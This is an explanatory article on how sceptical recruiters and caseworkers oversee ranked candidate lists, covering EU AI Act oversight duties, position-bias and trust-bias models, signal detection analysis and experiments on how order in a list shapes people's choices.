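# Human oversight of recommender systems by professionals who distrust the ranking

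## What a professional is asked to check in a ranked list

A recommender system is software that selects items or people from a larger pool and usually shows them in order of predicted suitability. Recruiters use these systems to find candidates, and job agencies use them to match unemployed people with vacancies. Frontline professionals, such as recruiters, caseworkers, nurses and police officers, decide on individual cases in their daily work. Many who work from ranked lists say they do not fully trust the order, but their employers, and increasingly lawmakers, still expect them to catch the software's mistakes. This is usually called human oversight, which means a person's duty and ability to notice and correct a system's errors before they do harm.

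For example, a recruiter at an agency might have to fill a payroll job for a haulage firm. In the morning she gets a list of 100 candidates, ranked by predicted match, and she should message about 20 of them by the end of the day. She has worked with the list for two years and thinks little of it, but she uses it every day. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports similar candidate numbers from the Danish job portal Jobindex, where recruiters view about 106 CVs per job and contact about 23.

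### How the software produces the list

The software compares a job advertisement with a CV and computes a score for the pair. Some systems feed both texts into one model, which predicts how well they match, but this is slow for very large pools. *Embedding-based Recommender System for Job to Candidate Matching on Scale* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes another method, used by the American job site CareerBuilder. It turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that similar texts have similar lists, and then finds the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the job's. With either method, the software ranks the candidates by score, keeps the top 100 and drops the rest.

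Each of these steps affects what the recruiter sees. A score predicts whatever outcome the engineers trained the model on, which may not be the outcome the recruiter cares about. Jobindex, for example, trained its model on candidates' replies to recruiters because it does not know who got the job. Sorting hides the differences between scores. Candidates 1 and 2 may be far apart and candidates 20 and 60 nearly tied, but the list shows only their order. The cut is the most drastic step and the least visible. With a database of 180,000 CVs, about the size of the Danish one, a list of 100 shows one CV in 1,800.

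In public services, the software often shows the professional deciding a person's case a risk score, which is a number predicting an outcome for that person, such as fraud or long-term unemployment. When an office works through its cases from the highest score down, it is using the scores as a ranked list.

The recruiter has information that appears in neither text. She remembers that the haulage firm turned down two people from large companies last year because it expected them to leave. She has heard that an employer in the next town is closing its accounts department in March. She once spoke on the phone to the woman now at position 64, whose CV looks thin because her job title was office assistant during the six years she ran a payroll. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that one hope behind human oversight is that people may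 judge single or unusual cases better than software does.

Such knowledge only helps with files that the recruiter opens. If she stops at position 30, the woman at 64 gains nothing from that phone call. Reading depth is how far down the list a professional looks before stopping. It is one reason for position bias, the tendency of items near the top to be chosen more often because of their position. Another reason is trust bias, the tendency of professionals to judge an item they have read more favorably because it ranks higher.

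### Distrust, reliance and two kinds of error

Trust and distrust are attitudes towards a system, and researchers usually measure them by asking people. Reliance describes behaviour, specifically how far a person's decisions follow the system's output. A person's reliance on a system may not match their trust in it at all. Our payroll recruiter, for example, may tell an interviewer that the ranking is hopeless and then contact 17 of its first 20 names.

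Even that would not show how much she relies on the list, because she might have picked the same 17 from a shuffled pile. To find out, someone has to compare her choices with and without the list, or move a candidate from position 40 to position 3 and see whether that candidate now gets a message. Similarly, a high rate of overrides, decisions that depart from what the system recommended, shows that professionals disagree with the software but not that they are right.

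They make two kinds of mistakes. A commission error is accepting a bad recommendation, and an omission error is missing a good option that the system ranked low or left out. An invented example shows why the difference is important for a list. Suppose the database holds 20 people who would suit the payroll job. Nine are among the first 30 names, three are between 31 and 100, and eight are not on the list. The recruiter reads the first 30 files and sends 20 messages, nine to suitable people and 11 to unsuitable ones. That makes 11 commission errors and 11 omission errors, counting the three suitable people ranked too low and the eight left out.

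Suppose she becomes much more suspicious. She goes through the same 30 files again, catches every weak candidate and sends only nine messages. This removes all the commission errors, but the 11 omission errors remain, and she has 11 messages left to send. Reading to the end of the list would turn up three of the missing people. She has to search the database herself to find the other eight, because being more suspicious of the candidates on the list doesn't help her find people who aren't on it.

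What a professional distrusts affects how she checks the list. Someone who acts on the belief that software cannot match people to jobs will ignore the list and search by hand, which can lead her past the cut-off. Her distrust can also turn into algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a system's output because it comes from an algorithm, even when the output is good. She then loses the nine suitable people near the top unless her own search finds them. If a colleague believes that the right candidates are among the hundred but in the wrong order, it makes sense to read the whole list, since stopping at 30 would contradict that belief. A recruiter who doubts a single candidate can open the file, check a date and drop that person, leaving the other 99 names where they were. Answers to a survey question about trust in "the system" cannot show which of these doubts a professional has.

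Researchers have studied the opposite failing, automation bias, for longer. It means following a system's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. The definition concerns what people do with information, not how much they trust the system, so it can also apply to a sceptic who skips the search because time is short.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output. They must also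 be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that someone can intervene. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in it. Neither article obliges the recruiter to correct any particular mistake. The Act names automation bias but no other cognitive bias, such as algorithm aversion. On paper, a professional who distrusts the ranking therefore looks like a good overseer, because she does not seem to have automation bias.

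The powers in Article 14 also fit commission errors better than omission errors. A recruiter can disregard or reverse a recommendation she can see. If the software cuts the candidate ranked 101st, the recruiter has no output on her screen to reverse, so the useful power is the more general one of not using the system and looking elsewhere.

Annex III of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, covers systems for the "recruitment or selection of natural persons", including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *Employment* page includes the example of a matching tool that gives recruiters scores and a "top 5". The Commission treats it as high-risk, even though recruiters can review, override or supplement the list, because the ranking is still a primary input to their decision. It says the same of software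 that ranks candidates for caseworkers at employment agencies, and adds that those caseworkers may rely on it heavily when applications pile up. A tool that only organises CVs into a searchable database is not classified as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists public-service software that ranks applicants for social housing by priority, allocates scarce hours of home care, flags benefit claims for a fraud check, or sets the order of patients in an emergency department. In the fraud example, a human case handler takes over after the flag, but the system is still high-risk because the flag determines who faces scrutiny and delay. The Commission published a draft of its formal guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026, with a consultation until 23 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

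None of this binds anyone yet. The duties for recruitment and public services were to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act, in force since 27 July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, the high-risk duties for the areas in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027. A private agency's recommender already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but employers now only have to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

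Data protection law is older and already applies. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that organisations planning for human oversight use it as a guide. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. People can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result when a contract or their explicit consent permits such a decision. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it.

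The United Kingdom rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and whoever judges this must consider, among other things, how far the decision came about through profiling. The test in both legal systems concerns reliance, so a caseworker who privately doubts every score but approves them all has not obviously added meaningful involvement.

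### When oversight can be effective

Lawmakers did not specify what makes oversight effective. Sterz and colleagues take its purpose to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs to do that. They argue that a person is effective if and only if four conditions are met.

Causal power means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to change something, such as a stop button that does not work. In recruiting, causal power includes the freedom to skip a name. It should also include a way to add one, which recruiters lack if their software cannot search the full database.

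Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would lead to. The payroll recruiter knows her client very well, but she may not know that the model penalises unusual job titles. Without that knowledge, she has no particular reason to look around position 64.

Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying focused on the task. The paper's example is someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Reviewing a hundred similar CVs before five o'clock is a different kind of strain, but it tests the same ability.

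The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the person has to want to reduce the risk. On this account, the first three conditions together are enough for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

Distrust is not one of the four conditions. At best it supports the one about intentions, because a professional who expects errors has a motive to look for them. It doesn't give her more time or let her see the candidates below the cutoff. It may even do harm, since people with too little trust in a system or too much confidence in themselves sometimes override correct output. The conditions come from conceptual argument, not measurement, and Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions of effectiveness are possible. The conditions are still useful as a checklist because they show how much oversight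 requires besides a critical attitude. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study that combines design workshops with work design theory, accepts the same conditions and adds that interface designers can also support the intentions by making checking satisfying and its purpose visible.

The next step, in March 2026, was *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework written after a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It defines oversight as deliberate activity, often distributed over an organisation, in which people monitor a system and intervene, rather than as a quality of one person. Oversight is effective, in this framework, to the extent that it makes harm rarer and less severe. A professional's scepticism alone does not meet the definition, because someone also has to assign her the task, train her for it and give her a place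 in a structure.

The framework separates the task from its oversight, although one person may do both, as the payroll recruiter does. It splits oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks at many cases together and can lead to retraining or redesign, while compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In the worked example on hiring, software scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. The hiring manager gets a warning when the sound is poor or the transcript unreliable, and can ignore the score. A technician monitors whether scores diverge between groups of applicants, and compliance officers decide whether a reported problem is a matter of fairness. Errors may still go undetected in this example because there are many applicants and little time to check each one.

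The division is helpful for a ranked list because the recruiter cannot see some errors. She can notice that a candidate is better than their CV suggests, but not that people with career breaks have ranked below position 100 all year, because that pattern shows only in the aggregate and mostly in files that nobody opened. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as the detection of signals, which first requires that the relevant information be available. The person must then be able to spot it and interpret it correctly. Intervening requires the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible under the circumstances. A professional may meet all of these preconditions for commission errors but lack the information needed to detect omission errors.

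In the opinion piece *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) puts even more emphasis on other people. She argues that professional judgement develops through contact with colleagues, developers and the people a decision affects, and that a precise-looking score may discourage someone from asking a colleague for advice. The worry is plausible, but Banks presents it as a likely effect and does not measure it.

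### The objection that oversight rules give cover

All of this assumes that oversight is worth having if organisations set it up properly, which Ben Green disputes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Drawing on a review of 41 policy documents, Green argues that people do not reliably make the corrections that the policies expect of them. If so, requiring human oversight does little to reduce the harm, and it also lowers the scrutiny the algorithm would otherwise get. Green calls this a loophole, because officials feel safe adopting a system they might have rejected, and when it fails they can blame the employee who was supposed to be watching.

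Organisations buy such systems hoping for better decisions than their staff make, and then appoint the same staff to supervise the systems. Sterz and colleagues also mention this irony.

Green proposes moving the burden from the individual to the institution. Before any rule relies on human oversight, an agency would have to justify the algorithm and show evidence that people can oversee it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the other half of the proposal, which is democratic review and approval. Article 14 of the Act contains no such requirements.

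The strength of the objection depends on its first part, which is a factual claim. Sterz and colleagues call the research mixed and cite cases in which operators did find automated systems' errors. Green wrote about government, but a recruitment firm can use its staff as cover in the same way. Staff who openly doubt the ranking make the cover more convincing, because a manager can tell a rejected applicant that nobody in the office follows the list blindly. To test that assurance, the firm would have to count how many weak recommendations its recruiters stop and how many suitable people they find below the point where they usually quit reading.

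## Models of how order shapes the choices of a sceptical reader

Both of those counts depend on how far a recruiter reads and how she judges the files she has read. Web search researchers have long separated these two factors because they wanted to learn from clicks which results people found useful, and position bias distorts clicks.

Their simplest tool is the position-based model. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, state it as a rule: a person clicks on a result if and only if she has looked at it and it is relevant. For a list of candidates this becomes

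P(chosen at rank k) = P(read at rank k) × P(accepted once read)

In this model, the chance that a file is read depends only on its rank, and once it is read, the chance of acceptance depends only on the candidate. Suppose a recruiter reads the file at rank 5 on nine mornings out of ten and the file at rank 40 on one. If she would accept a candidate 80% of the time after reading the file, that candidate has a 72% chance of getting a message at rank 5 and an 8% chance at rank 40.

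### Adding trust bias

The model assumes that a file's position in the ranking doesn't affect how people judge it. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2005), an eye-tracking study of people using a search engine, contradicts this assumption. Even among results that people had looked at and that were equally relevant on average, the higher ones got more clicks, an effect called trust bias.

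Agarwal and colleagues put it into the formula by giving each rank two acceptance rates, one for suitable items and one for unsuitable ones:

P(chosen at rank k) = r × [a × g + b × (1 − g)]

Here r is the chance that the reader reads the item at rank k, and g is the chance that the item is suitable. The rate a is how often the reader accepts a suitable item after reading it, and b is how often she accepts an unsuitable one. All of these except g can change with rank. If a is 1 and b is 0 at every rank, the formula reduces to the position-based model.

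*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) uses the same formula and points out that position bias removes clicks, because people don't look at some items, while trust bias adds clicks on items that don't deserve them. For a recruiter, position bias mainly leads to errors of omission, and trust bias to errors of commission.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the rates from millions of searches in Gmail and Google Drive in May 2018. Once people had looked at a relevant item, they rarely failed to click on it, whether it was first or fifth. They clicked on irrelevant items much more often near the top than lower down, and the difference was larger in Drive than in Gmail. The model with trust bias fitted the clicks better than the model without it. People searching their own mailbox usually know what they are looking for, and these lists had only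 five or six entries, so the effect may differ in size for a list of a hundred strangers' CVs.

If the pattern does carry over, distrust can remove only part of the ranking's influence. A recruiter who gives the ranking no credit judges the file at rank 3 as she would judge it at rank 28. Her rates a and b are then the same at every rank and the trust bias is gone, but the reading chance r has not changed. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) includes the case in which nobody sees anything below a cut-off rank, so every item there has zero chance of a click. A recruiter who always stops at 30 creates that case for everyone further down, including the woman at position 64.

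### A list of 100 candidates

In a hypothetical example, a recruiter has a ranked list of 100 candidates, of whom 20 are suitable. Twelve of the suitable candidates are in the top 30, and the other eight are spread evenly over the remaining 70 places. This ranking is useful but far from perfect, since a shuffled list would put about six suitable candidates in the top 30. The recruiter has no trust bias. Of the candidates whose files she reads, she accepts 90% of the suitable ones and 10% of the unsuitable ones, whatever their rank.

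If she reads 30 files, she accepts on average 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 suitable people and 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 unsuitable ones. The table compares these figures with the results if her judgement were better or if she read further down the ranking.

| Judgement | Files read | Suitable people accepted (of 20) | Unsuitable people accepted | Suitable share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 30 | 10.8 (54%) | 1.8 | 86% |
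| Perfect | 30 | 12 (60%) | 0 | 100% |
| Usual | 60 | 13.9 (69%) | 4.5 | 76% |
| Usual | 100 | 18 (90%) | 8 | 69% |

Perfect judgement adds only 1.2 suitable people, because the other eight are in files she never opens. Reading 30 more files with her ordinary judgement adds about three, but it also adds almost as many unsuitable people, since only about one file in nine below position 30 belongs to someone suitable. The extra reading is probably worthwhile if a wasted message takes two minutes and the vacancy is hard to fill, but it may well not be if each acceptance starts a fraud investigation.

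### Distrust as a stricter standard

The example assumes that the recruiter's judgement stays the same, but distrust might change it. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse how people tell one kind of thing from another, splits judgement into two quantities. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

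Let H be the share of suitable candidates that the recruiter accepts among the files she reads, and F the share of unsuitable ones. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Sensitivity, written d′, and the criterion c are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the recruiter tells suitable from unsuitable people. The criterion (c) measures how much evidence she demands before she accepts anybody. A positive c means she tends to reject people, and a negative c means she tends to accept them. If she accepts 90% of suitable people and 10% of unsuitable people, her d′ is 2.56 and her c is 0.

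General distrust raises the reader's criterion, c, but does not change her sensitivity, d′. If c rises to 0.5, she accepts 78% of the suitable candidates and about 4% of the unsuitable ones. From the same 30 files, she now picks 9.4 suitable people instead of 10.8, and 0.7 unsuitable people instead of 1.8. If she had instead learned to read CVs better, and accepted 95% of the suitable candidates and 5% of the unsuitable ones, she would have made both kinds of error less often than she did at first.

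Distrust leads to much better results if it also makes her read more files. With the stricter criterion and 60 files, she accepts 12.1 suitable people and 1.7 unsuitable ones. She accepts more suitable people and fewer unsuitable ones than she did originally, but takes twice as long.

When oversight is measured this way, the hit rate H depends on which files are counted. If a recruiter opens the files of 12 of the 20 suitable people and accepts all 12, a test that uses only opened files gives her an H of 1, even though the other eight are further down the list. A single list also contains few cases, and an H of 1 makes z(H) infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the usual correction, adding half a case to the hits and one to the total, and recommends estimating sensitivity over several tasks.

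The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines reliance as appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system gets good results but does not meet this definition. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise distinguishes losses caused by following advice too often or too rarely from losses caused by being unable to tell when to follow it.

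The second kind of loss appears to be large in real judgements. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. People who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in 34% of cases when it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases when it was wrong.

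People rejected 66% of right advice as well as 80% of wrong advice, so the 80% mostly reflects a general tendency to reject advice rather than good oversight. Treating the 34% of right advice they accepted as H and the 20% of wrong advice they accepted as F gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means little discrimination and strong resistance. The AI was right in roughly 62% of the disagreements, while people ended up right in about 52%, so they would have given more correct answers by always accepting its advice.

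Scepticism is sometimes justified in this model. Berger and colleagues show that a neutral criterion works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and that a stricter one is better when the person is more accurate. In one dataset, online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They were right 51% of the time without help, against 87% for the AI, and would have done better by accepting more of its advice. A recruiter who knows her client well may be more accurate than the AI, and then her distrust is useful. She needs to know whether she is, and she cannot judge that from a general feeling about software.

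People with strict standards can still be swayed by a recommendation. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some got no help, some got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. People without help had a strict criterion, around 1.16. A plain recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and one with an explanation and signs of uncertainty lowered it by 0.34. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling the cases apart, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the experiment is weak evidence about recruiters with 20 years of experience.

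### Stopping at enough candidates

In the models so far, the reading depth is a given number. Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023), in *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, explain where it might come from. They spent four months with a large European company whose human resources officers screened hundreds of applications per job and aimed to spend about a minute on each. Some officers searched the whole pool and others only part of it. They could compare candidates, but mostly they looked for people who met minimum requirements.

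Alvarez and colleagues model these habits as two problems. A screener who wants the best k candidates has to score everyone and take the k highest. The order in which she reads them doesn't affect her choice, as long as her judgement stays constant. A screener who wants k good-enough candidates goes down the list, accepts each candidate who reaches a minimum score, and stops once she has k. In this case, the order can determine who is chosen. If there is one place and two acceptable candidates, she picks the one listed higher and never evaluates the other. This result doesn't depend on whether the screener trusts the ranking.

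A recruiter with 20 messages to send faces the good-enough problem. On the invented list, with her usual acceptance rates, she would fill her quota after about 69 files. With a quota of 12, she would stop after about 29. Her manager could therefore shorten her reading by about 40 files by lowering the quota, without changing her opinion of the software.

Alvarez and colleagues simulated the effect of stopping early when filling six places from a pool of 120 candidates, where at least half the places had to go to members of a protected group. They ran each setting 10,000 times. When the order was random, stopping early gave a worse selection than reading everything, especially if the minimum standard was low. The gap shrank quickly once the order partly reflected quality. At a rank correlation of 0.5 between order and quality, the early stopper's selection was nearly as good in total quality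 as the best possible one. At a perfect correlation, the two were identical.

Total quality measures the outcome for the employer. In a pool with many strong applicants, a reader who stops early can do almost as well as possible and still choose mostly different people from those a full search would have chosen. The best candidate may be at the bottom of the list and miss out on the job because the reader never reaches the application, even though the employer loses little.

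Fatigue complicates the advice to read further. Alvarez and colleagues model it in two ways, both on a quality scale from 0 to 1. In one, a tired screener's scores get noisier, their standard deviation growing by 0.005 per file. In the other, her scores drift down by 0.005 per file, with less noise. Two identical candidates can then get different scores because one came later. A tired screener who stopped early chose better people than one who read the whole pool when scores were noisy, there were few top candidates and the minimum standard was at least 0.5.

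That result depends on how fast screeners tire. By the 101st file, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, half the length of the scale, which seems large. Alvarez and colleagues assumed this rate of fatigue rather than measuring it in the company's officers, and they expect people to dispute it. But some fatigue is plausible, and the table above ignores it. Suppose our recruiter's rates worsen to 80% and 20% for files 31 to 60. She still accepts 13.5 suitable people, almost as many as before, but the number of unsuitable people she accepts rises from 4.5 to about seven.

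Fatigue can also have a similar effect to trust in the ranking. If a reader's scores fall as she tires, a candidate at rank 28 has a worse chance than an identical one at rank 3, even if she does not trust the ranking at all. A break might help that candidate, but more distrust would not. The two causes should be distinguishable, because a tired reader rejects both good and bad candidates more often as she goes on, whereas the people in the Gmail and Drive logs kept accepting good items at every rank and were mainly too generous to bad ones at the top.

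### Why a doubter might start at the top

A professional who begins with the first name does not necessarily trust the ranking, though employers and researchers may take it as a sign of trust. Suppose the recruiter believes that the order is barely better than random, with seven suitable people in the top 30 instead of six. If she has time for 30 files, reading the top 30 gets her 6.3 suitable people on average, compared with 5.4 from 30 files picked at random and 5.0 from the last 30. She also has to start somewhere, and starting at the top takes no extra effort.

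The same reasoning appears in work on the secretary problem, a mathematical puzzle about hiring from applicants who arrive one at a time. Karisani, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues study a version in which the employer chooses the interview order, and they consider it natural to base that order on predictions of the candidates' value when these are available.

The argument fails if the recruiter has a better order of her own, such as sorting by years of payroll work, or if the software's order is worse than chance for the people she needs. For example, a model that penalises unusual job titles could rank most candidates sensibly and still place the people she needs too low.

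The argument also only addresses where to begin. If seven of the top 30 files are suitable and 13 of the other 70, the chance that a file is suitable falls from 23% to 19% at position 31. A reader who believes this has almost as much reason to open file 31 as file 30. If she still stops at file 30, the reason must be something other than the ranking's quality, such as a lack of time or a full quota.

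Should she also be more generous to people near the top? Some generosity can be rational. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard formula for the best threshold when someone checks statements for errors. Rewritten for candidates, it says that she should accept a person when the evidence in the file favours suitability by a factor of at least

β = [P(unsuitable) ÷ P(suitable)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a wrong acceptance) ÷ (value of a correct acceptance + cost of a miss)]

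If the values and costs balance out, β is the ratio of unsuitable to suitable people. The top 30 of the original list contains 18 unsuitable people and 12 suitable ones, so β is 1.5. The rest of the list contains 62 unsuitable people and eight suitable ones, so β is 7.75, and a file from there needs evidence about five times as strong. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) similarly concludes that a person should be readier to accept a signal when an alarm system has raised an alert than when it has not.

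A difference in acceptance between high and low ranks shows bias only if it is larger than the quality of the order justifies. For the recruiter who thinks the order is barely better than chance, the thresholds are 3.3 and 4.4, so she should treat the two groups almost alike. The formula also assumes that the file is new evidence, meaning information the software did not use, such as a phone call. If the software computed the rank from the same CV that the recruiter is reading, she counts the CV twice when she lets the rank reinforce it.

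### What the models assume

All of these models simplify how people read. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the results of a major search engine and found that simple position models explained the clicks poorly. The best model for the early ranks was a cascade model, in which people read from top to bottom and leave at the first worthwhile result. This is the good-enough problem with k equal to one. How far people read then depends on who is ranked higher, so the woman at position 64 is more likely to be read when the top of the list is weak. The position-based model cannot represent this, because it gives each rank a fixed chance of being read.

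The chance that a reader examines a result at a given rank also varies with the task. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) fits a separate curve for each search query and uses its shape to distinguish people who want one particular page from people who are gathering information. A recruiter probably reads a ranking differently when filling a routine payroll job than when filling a post that has been open for months.

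None of the formulas represents distrust, which is a more basic gap. In the position-based model, a recruiter who becomes suspicious reads no further down the list than before. A real recruiter might respond to her doubts by reading 60 files, and the example shows how much that would help. Finding out whether professionals do this would take experiments and usage logs.

Even good click data may not separate the causes of a low click rate. Agarwal and colleagues note that shuffling the results, the usual way to measure position bias, cannot identify trust bias. A low click rate at rank 5 in a shuffled list may mean that few people looked there or that those who looked were harder to please. When they allowed for trust bias, their estimates of how often people looked at the lower ranks went up, so some of the results that the plain model had treated as unread had been read and rejected. An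 employer can avoid this problem if the software records which files a recruiter opens, although she may also reject people from the summary line without opening their files.

The models also assume that we know which candidates are suitable. Recruiters find out whether the people they contact are suitable, sometimes months later, but hardly ever find out about the people they pass over. To put real numbers in the table, someone would have to judge a sample of the files that nobody read.

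## Experiments that vary the position of items in a list

To isolate the effect of position, an experimenter has to show the same item in different places. If people then choose it more often near the top, its quality can't explain the difference. But not every experiment shows whether position changed what people read, how they judged it, or both.

### Search results and hotels

The best-known early example is *In Google we trust*, a 2007 eye-tracking study by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues. American college students did ten search tasks. One group saw Google's own order, while the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for a second group and reversed all ten for a third. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the text under those links was less relevant. Students who got the worse lists examined them more closely but were still less successful.

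Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany. Students who saw the reversed list spent 38 seconds on the results page, compared with 17 seconds for those who saw the normal list. The result Google ranked first got about 80% of first clicks when it was shown first, 55% when it was shown second and 50% when it was shown last. Position had more influence than relevance on what the students looked at, but relevance had much more influence on what they clicked.

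These findings are more encouraging than those from 2007, but most of the students were taking courses related to library and information management. They also rated the results after clicking, so they may have rated their own choices more highly. The lists had only ten entries, and finding a good result in tenth place takes a few seconds, while our payroll recruiter has to get through 63 other names to reach the woman at position 64. Guan and Cutrell (2007) found in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* that even on a single page of results, people took longer to find the right answer when it was lower down, and missed it more often.

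A much larger experiment measured clicks and bookings separately. Ursu's 2016 dissertation *The Power of Rankings*, which became a journal article in 2018, analysed 166,036 hotel searches on the travel site Expedia. In about a third of them, Expedia had listed the hotels in random order instead of by relevance. With the random order, customers were about six percentage points more likely to click on a hotel in the top five than on one below position 20. Customers who had clicked through to a hotel's page, which had more pictures and reviews, were about equally likely to book the hotel wherever it was in the list.

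In terms of the position-based model, the order changed the chance that customers read about a hotel but not the chance that they booked it once they had. Under Expedia's usual ranking, by contrast, hotels near the top also got more bookings per click. This could be because better hotels were at the top, but someone who had only those data might conclude that a high rank made customers more willing to book.

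Ursu also tested why customers opened the top hotels. Expedia often puts an advertisement for an unnamed, discounted hotel at positions 5, 11, 17 and 23. This pushes the next hotel down one place without changing its rank among the hotels, so customers have no reason to think less of it, but they still clicked on it less often. Ursu concludes that people open the top hotels because looking further takes effort, rather than because they expect those hotels to be better. If the same is true of recruiters, they would still have their main reason for staying near the top after losing faith in the ranking.

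The data are not representative, because Expedia released only searches with at least one click and included an unusually large share that ended in a booking. Customers also make a judgement when they open a hotel's page, because they have already seen its price and star rating. The trust bias in the Gmail and Drive logs concerned clicks, which reflect this earlier judgement, so it does not contradict the finding about bookings.

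The participants in these experiments were all students or consumers. A traveller who picks a mediocre hotel from the top of the list mostly harms himself and doesn't have to explain the choice to a client. Experiments on hiring are closer to the work of frontline professionals, although most of their participants are not professionals either.

### An applicant dashboard with planted errors

Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, had 93 people act as recruiters. Ninety per cent were full-time students, mostly of psychology, and the average age was 23. Ten of the students had completed a seminar or internship in human resources.

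Each participant filled two jobs, head of a marketing department and branch manager of a psychosocial facility. For each job, they had up to ten minutes to pick the best five of ten applicants and rank them, using a clickable dashboard that they believed ran on AI. Its first page listed the applicants in order, with a score and some keywords for each. Clicking on an applicant opened pages about education, abilities and personality, and from there participants could open the applicant's chat with a chatbot. The researchers had deliberately placed two applicants too high and one too low in each list, and participants had to go beyond the first page to detect these errors.

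The researchers recorded the sequence of clicks, which gave them 186 search paths, two per participant. They found three strategies:

- **No search.** In 31 paths, participants opened no applicant's details and decided from the overview. None of these selections was free of errors, which is unsurprising because the overview didn't contain enough information.
- **Uneven search.** Participants opened the details of one or a few applicants much more often than those of the others.
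- **Even search.** Participants opened all the applicants' details about equally often.

Participants paid the most attention to the top-ranked applicant, who was the most viewed 36 times for the first job and 20 times for the second. They paid less attention to applicants ranked 8 to 10.

Malin and colleagues measured selection quality as the share of the five chosen applicants whom the participant had not wrongly ranked too high, and unevenness as the standard deviation of views across applicants. In the 155 paths with some search, a rise of 0.1 in unevenness went with a fall of about 0.10 in selection quality, or half a person in a shortlist of five. The number of detail pages that participants opened accounted for a little over a quarter of this link, since those who searched evenly also read more. Opening more chat histories made no clear difference, so the benefit of searching evenly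 seems to come from covering every applicant rather than from reading everything about them.

These figures are correlations. Participants chose their own strategy, and those who searched evenly may have been more careful in other ways. Together with the control variables, unevenness explained only about 11% of the variation in selection quality. The researchers also did not shuffle the ranking. The applicant at the top may have had a strong profile worth a second look, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of position on reading or judgement.

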